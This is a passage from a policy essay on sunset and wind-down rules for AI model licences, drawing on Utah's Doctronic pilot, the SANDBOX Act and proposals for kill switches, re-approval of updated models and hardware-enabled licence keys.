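Doctronic must send the state a monthly report, and a final one on harms, complaints and lawsuits within 30 days of the agreement's end. If an agreement ended when Utah's act is repealed on 1 July 2027, the final report would be due by 31 July, to an office that the repeal had abolished. The SANDBOX Act would give companies 72 hours to report an incident that harms a consumer, but their last scheduled report would be due 30 days before the waiver expires, so it would miss the final month.

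If the licensed model gives a clinic a wrong dose on 20 March 2029 and the clinic notices in May, the company should still have to report the error to a body that exists in May, such as a health ministry. Extending that duty for a year would be a small burden for a careful company. Keeping the logs that would explain the error is more awkward because they contain what users typed. Legislators should give the logs their own end date to avoid repeating the problem of the NSA's telephone records.

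### Who can still stop it

A regulator that keeps its power to revoke until the last lawful day, as the FDA does with COVID-19 products, must also be able to use it in time. The SANDBOX Act gives a company that breaks its terms at least 30 days to correct the problem before its waiver is revoked. That is reasonable in a two-year waiver but would take up at least a third of a 90-day wind-down.

It also matters which body can end the agreement. Doctronic or the AI office can do so at any time, but the state's medical board can only recommend it. In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office about the pilot. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that the board strongly recommended suspending it. The office met the board to discuss its concerns and kept the pilot going. The office may have been right, but because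 its job includes fostering innovation, it is an odd choice as the only public body that can end the pilot.

Several recent proposals would put an emergency power in a separate law, where a licensing sunset could not touch it:

- Under a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
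- Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that combines a blocking power with a duty of care for AI companies.
- The Center for American Progress wants the executive to be able to restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly an override by Congress.

The conditions in the last proposal are a response to the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, which the government neither published nor limited in time. The power to shut a model down is a good backstop, but it can't replace a regulator that can order small corrections during a wind-down. A department that can only shut a model down will either ignore a small problem or overreact to it.

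### Liability

A licence can protect a company from penalties for operating without permission and from claims by people it harms. Doctronic has only the first kind of protection. The state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain rules against it. Patients keep every legal remedy, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. The SANDBOX Act would likewise preserve consumers' existing right to sue for damages.

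Protection from penalties has to last through the wind-down period, or the licence would invite companies to break the law. There is little reason to add protection from lawsuits by injured customers. Congress kept phone and email companies immune after Section 702 lapsed because it wanted them to obey government orders, but nobody orders a company to sell an AI model. A company might switch its system off early to avoid being sued, which would hurt its customers but would also be fairly reliable evidence about the product.

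### When a new version needs a new approval

If the licence covers only the exact model that the regulator tested, each update needs another approval. A company that releases an update every two months would need 12 approvals over 24 months. If the licence covers anything sold under the same name, the model running in 2029 may be quite different from the one the regulator tested.

Part of the difficulty is that a model has several parts. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI into components that include computing power, data, source code, *model weights* (the numbers a model learns in training) and *system prompts* (the standing instructions a company gives it). Without changing the weights, a company could rewrite the system prompt and change overnight how the model handles medical questions.

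Under Dean Ball's draft statute, anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights or other parameters becomes the developer of the new model. This includes *fine-tuning* (training the model further for a particular purpose). In the example, a bank that fine-tuned the licensed model on its own letters might then need its own licence. The rule makes whoever changed the model responsible, but it does not cover system prompts.

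*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) borrows from aviation, where the US regulator approves an aircraft's design with one certificate and the manufacture of copies with another. Under a similar scheme, the company could run its approved model on ten times as many servers without new approval. But aircraft designs are more stable than AI models.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating mainly the developer as a whole, partly because some risks, such as sabotage by an insider, don't depend on a particular model's properties. Model versions would then matter much less. The drawback is that when a licence covering the whole company expired, all its models would have to stop on the same day.

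For a licence that covers one model, a sensible compromise depends on what has changed and on whether the statute is still in force.

| Change | While the statute is in force | During the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Fix for a newly found way around the safeguards | Allowed, with a report afterwards | Allowed, with a report afterwards |
| Compressed copy that is cheaper to run | Allowed if it passes the original tests again | Not allowed |
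| New system prompt for a sensitive subject | Allowed if it passes the tests on that subject | Only to make the model safer |
| Ability to make payments | New approval, same end date | Not allowed |
| Retraining on new data | New approval, unless the first one covered it | Not allowed |
| Larger successor model | New approval, same end date | Not allowed |

The ability to make payments needs approval even though the weights stay the same, because a model that can move money can do new kinds of harm.

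### Weights that nobody can recall

A hosted model stops when the company turns it off, but nobody can switch off copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

Ball's draft distinguishes downloadable weights from hosted access and from models that run on a user's own device. A time-limited licence needs the same distinction. A 24-month permission to publish weights is permanent in practice, so the regulator should assess it as if it had no end date. The time limit still works for the company's ongoing activities, such as selling support and releasing updates. It could also bind cloud companies that run copies for paying customers, but not hobbyists who run them at home.

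Some researchers would build the time limit into the chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a chip for a set amount of computation. After that, the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes time-limited licences that an authority can effectively revoke by refusing to renew them. If a chip needed such a licence for general use, the authority could disable the chip remotely, although the designers could limit this by always allowing a basic set of safe actions.

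A limit on computation does not set an end date, because a chip that is busy half the time takes twice as long to use up its key. These schemes also would not affect chips made without the mechanism.

Chip licences would also reverse what happens when a mandate lapses. After most lapses, the machines keep running if nobody does anything, but licensed chips run only while somebody keeps issuing keys. If the issuing body lost its legal power on 31 December 2028, the keys would run out and the chips would stop, including chips doing work that nobody had wanted to restrict. A sunset would then have a practical effect, probably a larger one than a sensible legislature would want.

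### Products built on the model

By 2029 many other products may depend on the licensed model. For example, a software firm might use it to draft discharge letters for hospitals. If the firm needs 60 days to move to another model and each hospital then needs 60 days to test the result, the change takes 120 days. A 90-day wind-down would end 30 days before the hospitals finished testing, even if nobody fell behind schedule.

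Earlier notice solves most of this. The licence could require the company to tell customers the end date when they sign up and remind them 180 days before it. The SANDBOX Act would make companies warn consumers at the start that the product is a temporary demonstration. It would also require a company that stopped within its first two years to report on how it had protected consumers.

Emailed notice doesn't help an AI agent that calls the model automatically. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates that software can read, with a public log of every revocation. Regulators could revoke a certificate after a serious incident, for example, or when a system changes beyond its approved scope. An agent could check the log each morning. For a planned ending, the log should show the end date months ahead, because an agent that first reads the date on the day itself will stop working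 that day.

Dependence can also make the regulator reluctant to end a licence. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, treats risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its level of catastrophic risk. Under a test like that, a model would look better every year as more clinics adopted it, even if its risk stayed the same. A regulator could correct for this by counting only the benefits that no other available model could supply.

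### How long the licence should be

Tests of an AI model go out of date even if the model stays the same, because users discover new ways to prompt it and other companies connect it to new tools. If the regulator relied on tests from March 2027 and never asked for new ones, those tests would be 22 months old when the statute ended, 25 months old after the wind-down, and nearly four years old on the last day of the reissued licence.

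Very short licences would keep test results current, but reviews and launch delays would take up much of the term. If a review takes three months, a six-month licence is under review half the time. Doctronic's 12-month term began when the parties signed in October 2025, but the service opened in January 2026, so nearly a quarter of the term passed before it had any patients.

A licence can last longer than the interval between tests. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would require audits of the leading AI companies every six months, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A two-year licence with tests every six months would give the company time to recover its costs and keep the regulator's evidence recent. A late result should suspend the licence automatically, or the schedule will slip as permit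 reviews have.

The regulator should release a model from its licence because the model's risk has fallen, not merely because newer models are better. The Ban Superintelligence Act, another American bill, would require permits for "advanced" AI, with a threshold that officials could move as technology improved (Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). A model that counted as advanced in 2027 could fall below the threshold by 2029 and no longer need a permit, even if it could still help somebody build a weapon.

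### Large firms and interrupted services

Critics of licensing argue that it suits large companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump* reports that the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, attacked the SANDBOX Act on similar grounds, warning that the White House might favour donors over smaller companies that could not buy influence.

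Fixed terms add to the problem because each renewal costs money. If a renewal costs $1 million every two years, a company with $5 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.01 percent of it on renewals, while one with $5 million would spend 10 percent. Regulators could reduce the burden by letting a small firm that fine-tunes a licensed model rely on the original tests and pay only to test what it changed.

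But letting licences run long after the statute expires protects large firms more than a fixed term does. After 31 December 2028 nobody new can get a licence, while existing holders can keep operating. Under the reissue rule, the company could have two years without a new competitor, and it would have good reason to hope that the legislature never renewed the statute. Ending every licence on one early date removes that advantage.

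The other objection is that a fixed end date interrupts services people need. The harm depends on how long a service's benefits last after it stops. According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas, so losing the service would matter. But if the AI renewed a patient's prescription for 90 days on its last day, the patient would have that long to find a doctor. A model that helps answer emergency calls provides no benefit once it stops, so the emergency service would need a tested replacement running before the licence ended.
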